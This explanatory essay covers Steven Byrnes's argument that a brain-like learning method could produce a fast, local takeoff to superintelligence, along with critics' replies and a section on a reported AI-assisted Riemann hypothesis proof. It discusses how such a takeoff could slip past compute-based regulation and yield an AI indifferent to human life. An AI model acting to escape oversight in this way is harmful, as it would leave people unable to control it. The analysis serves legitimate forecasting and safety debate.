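Byrnes estimates the research needed from the moment the new method first does something impressive that points towards AGI. Reaching that moment could take many years. From then on, he expects superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of work, which ten people could do in three years or less. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI agents take over AI research. He reads the scenario as requiring millions of person-years to cross the same gap.

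Byrnes models the last stage of development on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. It took a lot of work to make such a program as good as a skilled person, but very little more to make it far better. Byrnes expects the same of any method that doesn't learn by imitating people. He thinks anything that could stop such a method from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work.

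After that, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that pool what they learn. If they got stuck, they could consult roughly 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much more useful once somebody understood the outline.

### A takeoff without self-rewriting code

In Yudkowsky's version, the AI pulls ahead because it redesigns itself. Byrnes agrees this could happen, but thinks it would come too late to matter much, because an AI that was excellent at AI research would already be excellent at nearly everything else.

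People who expect language models to produce a fast takeoff usually think that AI will keep getting harder to improve, but that AI workers will increase the research effort even faster. Byrnes expects AI to be easy to improve once somebody has the right method (in Bostrom's term, recalcitrance will be low), so a few human researchers would be enough for a fast takeoff.

Byrnes puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at two years or less. At the low end, a single training run would go from one to the other, perhaps in the same week. The takeoff would be local because hardly anyone outside the project would have a reason to pay attention. The team would not need investors to pay for more chips, and its engineers could improve the model instead of preparing it for sale. The model might therefore reach superintelligence before the team had sold anything, in a world that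 otherwise looked much like today's.

Byrnes thinks this would undermine rules aimed at large data centres, because once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. The research leading up to the method would be even harder to control, because it consists of people testing ideas on toy models and publishing the results. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the restrictions failed to stop it from spreading, and the courts struck them down.

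Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, who can present their alternatives as safer. He sees one way to slow a takeoff deliberately, which is for a group far in the lead to keep its method secret and use the extra time for testing. He thinks this would gain months at best.

Limits based on computing power have a weaker version of this problem even if Byrnes is wrong. The estimate in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* implies that if a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train this year, an equally capable one could take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP or less next year. But the most capable language models still need large data centres when they first appear, so governments would have some time to act, whereas they would have almost none in Byrnes's scenario.

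### A brain's method without anyone's memories

Brain-like AI, as Byrnes uses the term, reverses the requirements of emulation, since researchers would need to understand how a cortex learns but would not need to scan anyone's brain. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says that someone will either reverse-engineer the cortex's learning method or reinvent something similar, so the builders might not study brains at all.

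Unlike Hanson's emulated lawyer, a brain-like AI would start with random settings and have to learn everything, so it would have no particular person's memories or character. It might also lack human motives, which worried Bostrom about such machines. Byrnes expects such an AI to be indifferent to whether people live or die unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first. He also researches whether developers could give it something like human social drives.

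He does think the case for its being conscious would be much stronger than for a language model, because it would work on the same principles as a brain. The questioner at Jane Street who took the "brain" in the basement for a human one would therefore have been partly right about Byrnes's version.

### Objections and answers

The most obvious objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025. People can overlook simple ideas like these, but nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was a better comparison. It was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar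 prize. Byrnes's strongest answer is that the cortex clearly learns somehow, even though decades of research have not explained how.

One objection is that language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes replies only that he doesn't believe it, and that everyone will probably find out quite soon.

Others expect AI agents to discover the new method themselves as AI research is gradually automated. Byrnes replied that he expected language models to help only about as much as search engines and programming tools do. That expectation now looks too low, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly through AI's help. He also argued that it doesn't matter who makes the discovery, because the danger he is writing about begins afterwards.

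The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed case against Byrnes in the comments. He argued that someone will have an inefficient version of the new method before anyone has an efficient one. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, so it would first work on a large cluster, possibly combined with a language model. Greenblatt expected such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also questioned the lesson from AlphaZero, estimating that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

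Byrnes doubted that mixing in imitation would help. He argued that a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said would get in the way of her understanding him. He added that a version of the method no better than a language model would not count against his estimate, because his 30 person-years start only when the method does something existing AI cannot.

This makes the estimate more likely to be right but less informative. The longer the new method lags behind language models, the more of its development happens before the count begins. As language models improve, the new method also has to be better before it impresses anyone, so it is closer to superintelligence by then. The world would also have more capable ordinary AI when the new method arrived, although Byrnes doubts that this would help much.

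Another commenter pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's method might therefore combine, say, twenty innovations, and researchers who had found only some of them would have a limited AI for years. Someone else replied that the modern steam engine also developed step by step, but a person who copies one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

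Greenblatt put the chance of a strict "brain in a basement" at about 3%. In that scenario, a team with less computing power than 32 leading chips of the time goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so his view includes slower cases that the 3% leaves out. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI could fully automate AI research.

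He also thought the huge investment in AI was evidence for a gradual takeoff, by about two to one, since the older picture had not led anyone to expect that investment. Evidence of that strength would move someone who was 50% sure of a sudden takeoff to 33%, but someone who was 90% sure only to 82%.

### What language models' own history suggests

Greenblatt had remarked that language models have a simple core too. A thirty-page guide could explain that core, yet the models took many years of research. Byrnes asked what that research had achieved and gave his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026).

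Byrnes relied heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than another tenfold.

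Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the network. Suppose the transformer is ten times as efficient as the older design in a small network and a hundred times in a large one. A developer who switches to it once and then only builds bigger networks will appear to gain another factor of ten from better algorithms, although nobody has improved them.

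Byrnes estimated that, apart from the transformer and one correction to how developers balanced data against network size, the core learning method had become less than ten times as efficient since 2018. As a check, he took a small model called nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggested that the 600-fold saving might break down as

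6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

If researchers get most of a method's gains soon after finding it, a brain-like method might also mature quickly. Byrnes considers this fairly weak evidence and adds that he has never trained a language model. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have driven most recent progress seems to conflict with this evidence, though Kaplan may be counting improvements in data and post-training that Byrnes lists separately. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would not depend on training data for its abilities. But it would still need experience to learn from, and choosing that experience could take a lot of work.

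In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argued that reinforcement learning had not changed the basic picture. Suppose that a random network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of solving some task, that imitation raises this to 1 in 1,000, and that reinforcement raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, imitation contributed log₂(10⁹⁷), or about 322 bits, and reinforcement log₂(900), or about 10. A commenter objected that some bits matter far more than others. For example, bits that slightly improve a model's reasoning may be worth much more than bits that store which pastry a bakery is famous for.

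Byrnes still holds his main claim. In the comments he wrote that people, especially over long periods, can do a kind of "figuring things out" that language models cannot do, "not now and not ever". He admitted that he found it tricky to say what this limit would stop the models from doing in practice.

### The Riemann hypothesis

At about the time Byrnes wrote this, Claude was failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports that Claude tried more than 600 approaches in late July. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found together. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the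 next day.

The proof doesn't refute Byrnes, because he never predicted that AI would be unable to solve the problem. He had imagined someone saying that companies would surely have solved it by now if they had spent billions of dollars on it, and had answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily." The proof even fits his point that a long search can fail although there is something to find. But it also suggests that such a search can end quickly with the help of capable AI, and it shows that it is risky to infer a permanent limit from what a model can't do now.

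He had also said that a hard problem may have a simple solution. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was more than 250,000 pages long, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". But five days after the announcement, a version with only 76,000 lines of Lean appeared, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed it. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler still.

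The proof is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's comparison of language models with search engines. TheZvi reprints Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked on a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested a crucial step that he thought would astonish other mathematicians. A search engine does not do this, but Alpöge set the direction, so the proof is not an example of an AI running a long project with no human help, which Byrnes's company test requires.

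In July, Byrnes had said that mathematicians could quickly understand AI's results using concepts they already had. The Riemann proof does derive from a known argument by Sergei Stepanov about a related problem. But mathematicians have not understood the proof quickly, perhaps because it is so badly written.

Mathematics also suits language models unusually well. Byrnes expects them to do best where there is a lot of human work to imitate and a computer can check the answers, and mathematics meets both conditions. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. By contrast, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the proof shows that models will soon be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse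 models trail rivals*.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. A new learning method is fairly easy to test, since researchers can train a small network with it and see how much it learns from the same experience. So the proof makes it somewhat more likely that AI agents will find the method Byrnes has in mind, if it exists. However, the agents that Epoch AI tested in October fell far short of a human-designed training method. If agents do find Byrnes's method, the takeoff might be as sudden as he expects, but the discovery would probably not happen in a basement, because the companies with the best agents also have the largest data centres.
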